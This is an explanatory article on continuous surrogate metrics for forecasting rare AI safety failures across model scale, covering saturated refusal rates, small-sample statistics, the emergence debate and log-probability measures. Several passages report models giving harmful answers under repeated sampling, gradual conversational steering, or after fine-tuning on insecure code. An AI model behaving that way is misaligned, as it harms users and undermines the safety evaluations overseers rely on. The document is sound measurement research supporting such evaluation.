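# Continuous surrogate metrics for tracking AI safety behaviour across scale

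## What pass rates and refusal rates hide

In AI safety testing, a continuous surrogate is a quantity that varies by degrees and is measured in place of a yes-or-no target behaviour, such as complying with a request for weapon instructions. Developers usually report the target behaviour as a rate, such as the fraction of test requests the model complied with. A rate is easy to read and measures the behaviour people care about, but it cannot go below 0 or above 1. A well-trained model's rate tends to be close to one of those limits, where a large change in the model can leave the rate unchanged. Some other quantities keep changing there, such as the probability that the model assigns to a harmful answer or its average error in predicting text. Whether those changes predict anything about the target behaviour is a separate and harder question.

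### From a probability to a 0 or a 1

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car", and softmax gives 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The software draws one token at random with those probabilities, so it picks "car", the lowest-scoring word, about one time in ten. It then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again.

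Developers can adjust the token probabilities by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at 2 it falls to about 0.50. Greedy decoding skips the random draw and always takes the most probable token. Another common setting discards all but the few most probable tokens before drawing. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature alone leaves every token with a probability above zero. Any response of finite length, including a harmful one, is therefore possible under plain temperature sampling, whereas greedy decoding gives some responses a probability of zero. Claims about rare behaviour therefore apply to a model together with its sampling settings.

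Once the response is complete, a judge decides whether it shows the target behaviour. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for fixed phrases, or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function that takes a prompt and response and returns 0 or 1. Some judges grade the response on a finer scale first. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that gives one of five marks between 0 and 1, and counts a mark of 0.75 or more as harmful. Once the marks are converted to 0 or 1, a near miss and a flat refusal both count as 0.

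Averaging the zeros and ones gives the familiar figures:

- The **pass rate** is the share of test items on which the response meets the test's standard.
- The **refusal rate** is the share of requests that the model declines. A high one is good on harmful requests and a fault on harmless ones, where developers call it over-refusal.
- The **attack success rate** is the share of attacks that bring out the target behaviour.

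Attack success rate depends on how many attempts count as one attack. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts at the same goal have a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published claim that one method was better than another, based on the first method's best-of-392 rate, 0.89, and the second's single-attempt rate, 0.31.

### The quantities underneath

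Each response to a query is scored 0 or 1, but the probability that a sampled response shows the target behaviour can take any value in between. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the query's elicitation probability. A rate on a test set estimates the average elicitation probability of the queries in it.

Researchers can also skip the sampling and read the model's probabilities directly. The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, given the text before it. In natural logarithms, "cat" above has a log-probability of −0.42 and "car" has −2.31, while a one-in-a-million token would have −13.8. The probability of a longer text is the product of its token probabilities, so their logarithms add. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the log-probability of an answer as the sum of its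 tokens' log-probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the preceding answer tokens. Scoring a fixed text token by token, instead of letting the model write its own, is called teacher forcing.

Pretraining loss applies the same idea to text in general. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average negative log-probability per token that the model assigns to held-out text, which it did not train on, so a lower loss means better prediction. A scaling law is a curve, often a power law, that researchers fit to show how a quantity such as loss changes with scale.

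"Scale" here can mean model scale or query volume. Model scale is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), or the amount of data or computing power used to train it. Query volume is the number of queries or attempts that one trained model receives. Increasing model scale produces a different model, whose elicitation probabilities may be higher or lower, while increasing query volume gives rare responses more chances to appear without changing any elicitation probability.

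Post-training takes place between pretraining and release. It turns the text predictor into an assistant and includes its safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the goal of post-training as an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Post-training can greatly change how a model answers a dangerous question, but pretraining loss cannot reflect this change because it is measured beforehand.

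### When the rate reaches the end of its range

The same card gives an example of saturation. Anthropic reports that its five most recent models responded harmlessly 99.90% to 100% of the time to single harmful requests about child safety, sent without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions). Three of the five scored exactly 100%. Even if one of those three were a hundred times more likely to fail than another, these scores would not show it. But in longer conversations, where a simulated user steers gradually towards the harm, the same five models behaved appropriately throughout only 84% to 89% of the time.

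The usual remedy is a harder test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a set of difficult conversations drawn from real use, which OpenAI introduced because its earlier standard tests had become "relatively saturated". OpenAI has also dropped two tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) because recent models saturate them. The score on one of the tests it still runs has reached 99.99%. A harder test lets the rate vary again, but it breaks the series of results. OpenAI warns against comparing its new figures with most of those in earlier cards. It also built the harder set around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not describe ordinary traffic. Anyone who wants to follow one behaviour across five generations of models therefore has only several short series of results, each from a different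 test.

The usual error bars are also misleading for saturated scores. The standard error of a rate *r* measured on *n* items is usually calculated as √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), which is zero when *r* is 0 or 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this wrongly suggests certainty, and that when *r* is close to 0 or 1 the error bar can extend beyond the possible range. Anthropic's child-safety figures show both problems. The scores of 100% have no margin, and the score of 99.90% has a margin of ±0.15 points, which reaches above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other intervals that stay inside the range and keep a sensible width at its ends.

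### When the test is too small to see the failure

A result with no failures puts an upper limit on the true failure rate. If that rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate. This is called the rule of three, and drug safety researchers have used it for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its regulatory use for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

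A clean run of 300 trials puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 1%, with 95% confidence, but it barely distinguishes between rates below that. A model that fails once in a thousand queries has a 74% chance of a clean run, and one that fails once in a million has a 99.97% chance. A clean run therefore favours the safer model by odds of only 1.35 to 1.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that such tests still have value, and the calculations support this for common failures. A run with no failures on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by nearly 14. When both rates are a hundred times lower, the same result raises the odds by about 3%. To keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts if the true rate is 1%, and almost 300,000 if it is one in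 100,000. Detecting a trend takes even more prompts because it requires comparing models. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts for each of the two models.

These calculations make the test look more informative than it is. Many test sets consist of variations on a few templates, so their prompts are not independent. With families of 25 prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, 300 prompts carry roughly as much information as 88 independent ones, and the 1% limit rises to about 3.4%. Judge errors also matter. If the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless responses, a model that never misbehaves will still show an average failure rate of *f*, according to a formula set out by Chouldechova and colleagues. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate therefore obscures a true failure rate of one in a thousand. Finally,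 the limit of 3/*n* applies only to queries like those in the test.

The same shortage of trials occurs within each query. Three clean responses to one prompt are compatible, at the 95% level, with an elicitation probability as high as 63%. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three samples, which is weak evidence that any given pair is safe. Far more sampling can reveal many more failures. Angell and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to 1.6% of queries under greedy decoding, but at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them within 10,000 random samples per query.

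### A trend that the test misses

Suppose a developer trains five models, each larger than the last, and the probability of some dangerous response rises tenfold at every step. The developer tests each model on 300 independent queries, scored by a perfect judge.

| Model | Failure probability | Its logarithm (base 10) | Chance of no failures in 300 queries | Expected failures in 1 million queries |
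|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest) | 1 in 10 million | −7 | 99.997% | 0.1 |
| B | 1 in 1 million | −6 | 99.97% | 1 |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | −5 | 99.7% | 10 |
| D | 1 in 10,000 | −4 | 97.0% | 100 |
| E (largest) | 1 in 1,000 | −3 | 74.1% | 1,000 |

There is about a 72% chance that none of the five tests shows a failure. The developer would then have measured a failure rate of zero for every model, even though the risk grew ten-thousandfold from the first to the fifth. If the trend continues, a sixth model fails once in 100 queries, and its test has a 95% chance of showing at least one failure. To anyone who reads only the rates, the behaviour would seem to have appeared suddenly in the sixth model. But the base-10 logarithm of the failure probability rose by exactly one with each model, so someone who knew its value for the first four could have predicted the fifth and sixth by extending a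 straight line.

The last column shows why zeros in a small test offer little reassurance. It holds each model fixed and raises only the number of queries, from 300 to a million. Jones and colleagues say that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day.

### What a surrogate has to do

The example gives the failure probabilities, which a developer would not know in practice. A developer with 300 queries cannot directly measure a probability of one in 10 million, and so needs either a better way to estimate it or a substitute quantity that is easier to measure.

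A useful surrogate must change while the failure count is still zero, and by more than its measurement noise. This is the easiest requirement to meet, since nearly any log-probability changes from one model to the next. The change must also follow a curve that researchers can fit to the few models they have and extrapolate to one they have not yet built. The example again made this easy by assuming a perfectly straight line.

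The surrogate must also convert back into the rate of the target behaviour. This requires a link function, a fitted curve that maps values of the surrogate to rates, and a stable one may not exist. For instance, the probability of one particular harmful sentence is easy to compute, but Jones and colleagues caution that it may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions in some other wording. Similarly, pretraining loss can fall along a smooth curve while what the model refuses depends on post-training. A surrogate can therefore meet the first two demands and still fail to predict the rate. The evidence has to establish whether any surrogate has a link function that holds for larger models or higher query volumes than those used to fit it.

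## How a scoring threshold turns steady change into a jump

In the example of six models above, a dangerous response seemed to appear suddenly because the tests of the first five were too small to catch it. In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued over a similar effect while trying to explain why large language models seemed to acquire new abilities all at once, using examples mostly from arithmetic and exam questions. The argument matters for safety because much of the case for preferring continuous surrogates to rates came from it, and a 2022 proposal applied the same idea to dangerous behaviours.

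### Abilities that appeared at a certain size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot against model scale, performance stays near random guessing up to some size and then rises well above it, so extending the curve from the small models would not have predicted the rise. On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

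Word in Context, a test of word meaning, is another case where such a curve was misleading. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at its largest size of 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's later PaLM model, which had a similar design, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues warned that risks could emerge in the same way as abilities.

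They also raised the main objection to their own finding. Many of the tests used exact match, which gives a point only if the model's answer is identical to the reference answer, and they noted that this could make gradual improvement on long answers look sudden. For six of the emergent tasks, they therefore measured the loss on the correct answer, which improved steadily even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete. Jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers, and they couldn't tell from the smooth loss curves at what size the score would start to rise.

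### Fifty tokens that must all be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the objection into a mathematical model in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* If an answer has *L* tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then it gets the whole answer right with probability *p* to the power *L*. For a 50-token answer, the probabilities are as follows.

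| Probability that each token is right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Log-probability of the whole answer | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | −11.2 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 5 | −5.3 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | −2.6 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 61% |

Going from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of mistakes but raises the score by just half a point, while going from 0.95 to 0.99 removes only two mistakes per answer and raises the score by 53 points. Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that the ability appeared at the end.

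To connect this with model scale, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss per token falls as a power law, ℓ = (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a constant and α is negative. Since *p* = e^(−ℓ), the exact-match score for an *L*-token answer is e^(−*L*ℓ), which reaches 50% when ℓ = 0.69/*L*. A five-token answer reaches 50% when *p* is 0.87, but a 50-token answer requires a *p* of 0.986, and so a larger model. The model size at which the ability seems to appear therefore depends partly on how long the test's answers are.

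Under this formula, the curve is sharp but predictable in principle, a distinction the word "emergent" obscures. The negative logarithm of the score is *L*ℓ, which is itself a power law in *N*, so a developer could extrapolate exact match directly if the test were large enough to measure the small models' scores. A 300-question test usually is not. On such a test, a model in the first row of the table would almost certainly score zero, and one in the second row would score zero about one time in five.

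### The general form, and what it assumes

Exact match belongs to a wider class of tests. In each, a response has an underlying score *s* that varies by degrees, and the test records a 1 whenever *s* reaches a cut-off. For exact match, *s* is the number of correct tokens and the cut-off is *L*. For a multiple-choice question, *s* is the probability of the right option minus that of the most likely wrong option, and the cut-off is zero. The harmfulness judge described earlier works the same way, with a cut-off of 0.75.

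Suppose that each model's scores follow a bell curve, that the cut-off lies three standard deviations above the smallest model's average, and that each larger model raises the average by one standard deviation. The shares of responses above the cut-off for six successive models are then 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. If the scores are only a third as spread out and nothing else changes, the shares for the third, fourth and fifth models are 0.1%, 50% and 99.9%, and those for the first two are practically zero. The jump therefore looks more abrupt when the scores vary less within each model, relative to the difference between successive models' averages.

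Schaeffer and colleagues showed that they could produce such jumps deliberately. They trained a series of autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with classifiers of handwritten digits by giving credit only when the network labelled every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a threshold is enough to produce a jump, but not whether thresholds caused the jumps that Wei and colleagues had reported.

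The formula *p* to the power *L* also needs stronger assumptions than the general pattern does. Multiplying the separate token probabilities gives the exact result for a single question, but the formula replaces them with one average *p*. If a model's mistakes are concentrated in a few answers, it will do much better than the formula predicts. For example, a model that gets 95% of answers entirely right and every token of the rest wrong has an average *p* of 0.95, but its exact-match score is 95%, not 8%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but defend the formula as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published curves.

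The formula also assumes that only one string counts as correct, which is true for sums but not for compliance with a harmful request.

### Rescoring the old results

If the scoring rule causes the jump, then rescoring the same outputs with a more gradual measure should remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models grew. It improved smoothly under token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match, so it had earlier scored zero because the test was too small to detect its ability.

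They then turned to BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. In a list annotated by hand, emergent abilities appeared under only four of its 39 preferred scoring rules, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. LaMDA's scores had jumped on several multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score (the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer). Some jumps may also have been due to chance, since BIG-Bench offers some 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 families of models, and a few of the roughly 88,000 combinations would show sharp curves by accident.

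*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) raises several objections to this explanation. Token edit distance treats 2724 as nearly right when the answer is 9724, although the error is 7,000, so smooth improvement on this metric may have little to do with arithmetic. Some of the smooth curves use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to almost 100% look modest. The statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench was also strict. It divides the full range of a series of scores by a typical step between neighbouring models, and only values above 100 counted as emergent. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give a value of 8.5, so they would not count.

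The objection about edit distance seems the most serious for anyone choosing a surrogate, because one can always find some quantity that changes smoothly. A related point, raised in a ReFORM Reading Group presentation on the paper (2026), is that it is unclear whether many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probability. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported abilities were mirages, and said that nothing in their paper ruled out real ones.

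### A threshold in pretraining loss

The most direct challenge came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and ran the copies on 12 English and Chinese test sets. On each test, the results of all three models fell on the same curve when plotted against pretraining loss. On eight tests, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Those four were the English exam questions in MMLU, the Chinese exam questions in C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

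Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on the two exam sets with continuous measures. The first, the probability that the model gives to the correct option, also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. Saturation does not explain this. With four options, a model that knows nothing gives the correct one a probability of 25% on average, and softmax is sensitive to score changes in that range. If all four scores were equal and the correct option's score then rose by 0.1, its probability would go from 25% to 26.9%. An average over the 14,042 MMLU questions in the test would reveal a change of that size.

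The Brier score was harder to interpret, because it did improve before the threshold. Du and colleagues argued that this improvement did not reflect any ability to answer the questions. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is better, though it is no more able to answer the questions. Only scores below 0.75 therefore count as evidence of ability, and the models did not get below it until the loss reached the threshold. Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA results of Schaeffer and colleagues. They estimated the score that random guessing would get on each of the four tasks and concluded that only the largest model did better. This second argument is weaker, because they had to guess how the earlier paper had scaled its Brier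 scores.

Xia and colleagues found that the log-probability of correct answers improves smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues pointed out in reply that the log-probability of the wrong options improves as well, because the model is getting better at predicting text of that kind, and the two separate only late in training. A surrogate based only on the log-probability of the correct answer can therefore improve smoothly while the model still cannot pick that answer out.

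After the change of measure, the curve still bends, but performance then rises gradually instead of leaping from nothing to mastery. The figure of 2.2 is specific to one mixture of training text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so it does not transfer to other models. Even so, a developer whose models all had losses above 2.2 could not have forecast the bend, because the probability of the correct option was flat in that range and the loss declined smoothly, with no sign that 2.2 was special. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets the result as moving the debate from whether a measure is continuous to how its values compare with the baseline for the task.

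### When the same model turns out two ways

All of these studies drew their curves from one training run at each size, or very few. A run depends on a random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing only the seed. They trained small models on additions of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones, using 200 seeds at each of several widths and depths. For a second task, counting, they used 250 seeds per size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, those that handled the longer problems well and those that failed, with few in between.

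Exact match scoring could have produced the two groups, so Zhao and colleagues devised a continuous counterpart. For each answer, they computed the loss on every token under teacher forcing and kept the largest, then averaged these maxima over the test set. They used the maximum because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, and averaging the loss over 40 digits would hide it. The results still formed two groups, even though this metric has no cut-off.

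They found the same pattern in a more realistic setting. Training hundreds of language models from scratch would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this with 80 seeds for each mixture:

- With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format.
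- With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more.
- Above 20%, every run reached roughly the level of guessing or better.

At 10%, the distribution of MMLU loss across the 80 runs also had more than one peak (a test rejected a single peak, *p* < 0.001). The ordinary training loss of the same runs formed one smooth peak, so the split was not visible there. A larger, 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model consistently did at least as well as guessing on the 10% mixture.

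On this account, the chance that a run succeeds changes gradually with model size. In the addition task, the share of runs with an accuracy above 20% generally grew smoothly as the models got larger, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. The most common result jumped when successes began to outnumber failures. One underlying change was abrupt, because no run succeeded below a minimum size. That minimum was much smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded.

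This can mislead anyone who fits a curve to one run per size. Suppose that successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises in a straight line, from 13.5% to 81.5%. A developer who trains each size once will see only scores of 5% and 90%, none of them near that line. The five scores have a 57% chance of showing a single clean jump, which may fall at the second, third, fourth or fifth model. They have a 41% chance of dropping at least once as the models grow, and a 2% chance of not changing at all. Two developers who use identical methods and measure their models correctly could therefore publish opposite findings about emergence.

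Testing the models more thoroughly would not help, because the uncertainty comes from variation between training runs, and more queries only give a more precise score for the run the developer already has. Estimating a success rate of about 50% to within ten points would take nearly 100 training runs at that size, which is infeasible for a large model. A forecast for the next model should therefore give a probability of success and an expected score if it succeeds, but one run per size is too little to estimate either.

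It is less clear how common such splits are in ordinary pretraining. Zhao and colleagues used toy tasks and partly randomised models, and chose conditions in which they expected splits. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looked for them in Pythia, a family of open research models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Certain abilities appeared abruptly during training, when the model learned the attention patterns (which earlier tokens to draw on) that the task needed, and the timing varied with the seed. *PolyPythias* (2025), however, examined fifty pretraining runs and found performance largely stable across seeds. But it summarised the seeds by their median and interquartile range, which can miss a minority of runs that behave differently. The models also did no better than chance on the harder tests,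 where a split would be most likely once some runs began to succeed.

### Where the dispute stands

Later studies have added evidence both for and against sudden jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that analysed public results for 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. This counts against the idea that abilities appear suddenly at the same size in all models. It is weaker evidence about individual model families, since a curve averaged over many families will look gradual if each one jumps at a different point.

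By contrast, the same survey describes a study in which Gu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of web text and synthetic biographies. They found sharp transitions in how much biographical knowledge the models acquired as either model size or the share of biographies grew. The transitions remained when they measured validation loss, which has no threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a small model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, but these occurred during training, not across model sizes.

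*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still cannot tell which ones reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. Rescoring the same outputs with a continuous measure is a good way to check whether a threshold made steady progress look like a jump. Some jumps remain after rescoring, and for those the continuous measure may not give earlier warning than the pass rate.

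## Measures built from the log-probability of a fixed answer

Most of the continuous measures in the dispute over emergence, including the Brier score and the probability of the correct option, start from the log-probability that a model assigns to an answer the researcher wrote in advance. Researchers then adjust this number for length, compare it with the scores of other answers, or convert it into a right-or-wrong score. Comparing answers brings the measure closer to an ordinary test score but tends to weaken its relation to model scale.

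### Scoring one answer

To score the answer "in a pouch" to the prompt "Question: Where does a baby kangaroo live? Answer:", a researcher appends the answer to the prompt and runs the model over the whole text. One run, called a forward pass, is enough because the model computes probabilities for the next token at every position, using only the text before that token. The researcher then looks up the probability of each answer token at the position just before it. The probabilities might be as follows.

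| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| … Answer: | in | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| … Answer: in | a | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| … Answer: in a | pouch | 0.20 | −1.61 |

For a prompt *x* and an answer *a* with tokens *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the total score is *S*(*a*) = Σ log P(*a*ⱼ | *x*, *a*₁ … *a*ⱼ₋₁). Teacher forcing puts the answer's tokens, such as "in" and "a", into the text even if the model would have written something else. In this example, the log-probabilities add up to −2.81, which corresponds to a probability of 0.06.

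This calculation has no sampling error, and computing a probability of one in 10 million takes no more work than computing one in ten. But it covers only one exact wording, so an alternative such as "in its mother's pouch" adds nothing to the score, and it applies only to sampling at a temperature of 1.

A shorter variant scores a single keyword after an opening the researcher supplies. The probability of "pouch" after "in a" is 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the whole answer. Jones and colleagues used both versions to study requests for dangerous substances. They point out that the keyword version takes no more compute and gives higher probabilities, but matches a real attack only if the attacker can write the start of the model's response. The keyword score leaves out the probability that the model would begin that way. If safety training cut the chance of the opening "in a" to one in a million,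 the keyword could still score 0.20, although the model would give the full answer only once in 5 million tries.

### Adjusting for length and familiarity

Suppose the test also lists two wrong answers, "in a nest" and "underground", and the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) treats "underground" as one token.

| Answer | Tokens | Bytes | Probability | Total | Per token | Per byte |
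|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in a pouch (correct) | 3 | 10 | 0.060 | −2.81 | −0.94 | −0.28 |
| in a nest | 3 | 9 | 0.015 | −4.20 | −1.40 | −0.47 |
| underground | 1 | 11 | 0.080 | −2.53 | −2.53 | −0.23 |

"Underground" has the highest total score. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so totals tend to favour short answers. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a note from the group behind a widely used testing program, describes three ways to adjust for this or for other differences between answers.

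Dividing by the number of tokens gives the average log-probability per token, and "in a pouch" then scores highest. But this average depends on the tokenizer. If another model split "underground" into three tokens and gave it the same total probability, its score would be −0.84, again the highest, even though the two models assigned identical probabilities to all three answers. EleutherAI leaves this measure out of its program for that reason. In *Under the Influence* (2026), the tokenizer splits "only" into two tokens but keeps "even" whole, so averaging per token would shift a comparison between them for reasons unrelated to grammar.

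Dividing by the number of bytes avoids this problem. A byte is a unit of stored text, one for each plain English letter or space, and the count does not depend on the tokenizer. Researchers often report the result as bits per byte, which *TokEval* (2026) defines as −*S*/(*B* ln 2), where *B* is the number of bytes. "In a pouch" scores 0.41, and lower is better. But "underground" wins again in the example because it is the longest word on the list. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers instead. It proposes stating in advance how likely each answer length is and calculating the probability of each answer on that assumption, which reduced the bias in Oostermeijer's tests. The choice matters less when the answers are similar in length. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing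 language models, reports only minor differences between per-token and per-character scores in that case and when answers are fairly long.

The remaining adjustment subtracts the log-probability of the answer without the question, giving *S*(*a*) − log P(*a*). As *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains, this measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. If "in a pouch" had a log-probability of −11 on its own and "underground" had −9, the question would raise these values by 8.2 and 6.5, so the correct answer, "in a pouch", would score higher. This adjustment removes the advantage of phrases that are common regardless of the question, but it requires a second forward pass, and the score is no longer the log-probability of anything the model might write.

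### Comparing one answer with others

None of these adjustments accounts for how the other answers score. Researchers can do this by dividing the probability of each answer by the sum for all the listed answers. In the example, the total is 0.155, so "in a pouch" gets 38.7%, "in a nest" 9.7% and "underground" 51.6%. This cancels any improvement that raises the probabilities of all the listed answers by the same factor, such as better prediction of text about animals. It also hides that the model gives 84.5% of its probability to responses that are not on the list.

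Accuracy then gives one point if the correct answer has the largest share, and here it gives none. The Brier score sums the squared differences between these shares and their ideal values, which are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Here it is 0.65, slightly better than the 0.67 for three equal shares, so it gives the model some credit that accuracy does not. But it still depends on which wrong answers the test lists.

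A margin is the log-probability of one answer minus that of another. The margin of the correct answer, "in a pouch", over "underground" is −0.29, and it would turn positive if the correct answer became the more probable one. Well-chosen pairs can remove much of the unwanted variation. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) used pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", which contain the same words and so do not differ in length or word frequency.

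Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a log-probability margin to measure misalignment. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and that this largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as teaching material. Nadaf repeated the comparison on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The margin was the difference in log-probability between a misaligned answer and an aligned answer of matching length, averaged over the test questions.

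He gave three reasons for preferring the margin to a judge's verdicts. First, the judge graded answers from 0 to 100 but used only about ten different marks, so a rate with a cut-off at 30 mostly counted how often it gave one of them. Second, its verdicts did not separate the two kinds of training data. It marked 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version, the opposite of the expected order if the difference is real. Third, a margin is differentiable, so he could calculate how the first training step would change it. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, that step moved the margin further towards the misaligned answers with the insecure code than with the teaching version. The margin may have picked up a change too small for the judge to detect, or one that has little effect on what the model writes.

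A margin can also rise because the aligned answer became less probable while the misaligned answer's probability stayed the same, so Nadaf reports each answer's log-probability separately where he can.

### How comparison weakens the relation to compute

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how the relation between score and training compute changes at each step from log-probability to accuracy. They used twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and series of models from five open families: Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360. Some series contained models of different sizes, such as Pythia's, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Others contained checkpoints saved while training a single 7-billion-parameter model. For every question, they calculated the correlation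 between compute and score across the models in a series.

On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. Converting it to a probability did not change rank correlations, since the models stayed in the same order. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed answers reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Using the Brier score changed this share little, and using accuracy reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Across all combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, the measures followed this order 82% to 90% of the time, depending on the type of correlation.

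Part of the last drop in correlation comes from scoring answers as 0 or 1. Suppose a series has eight models, and only the largest answers a question correctly. The score never falls as compute increases, but its rank correlation with compute is only 0.58. If the four largest models answer correctly, the correlation is still only 0.87. This effect cannot explain the much larger drop at the previous step, because a share of the probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

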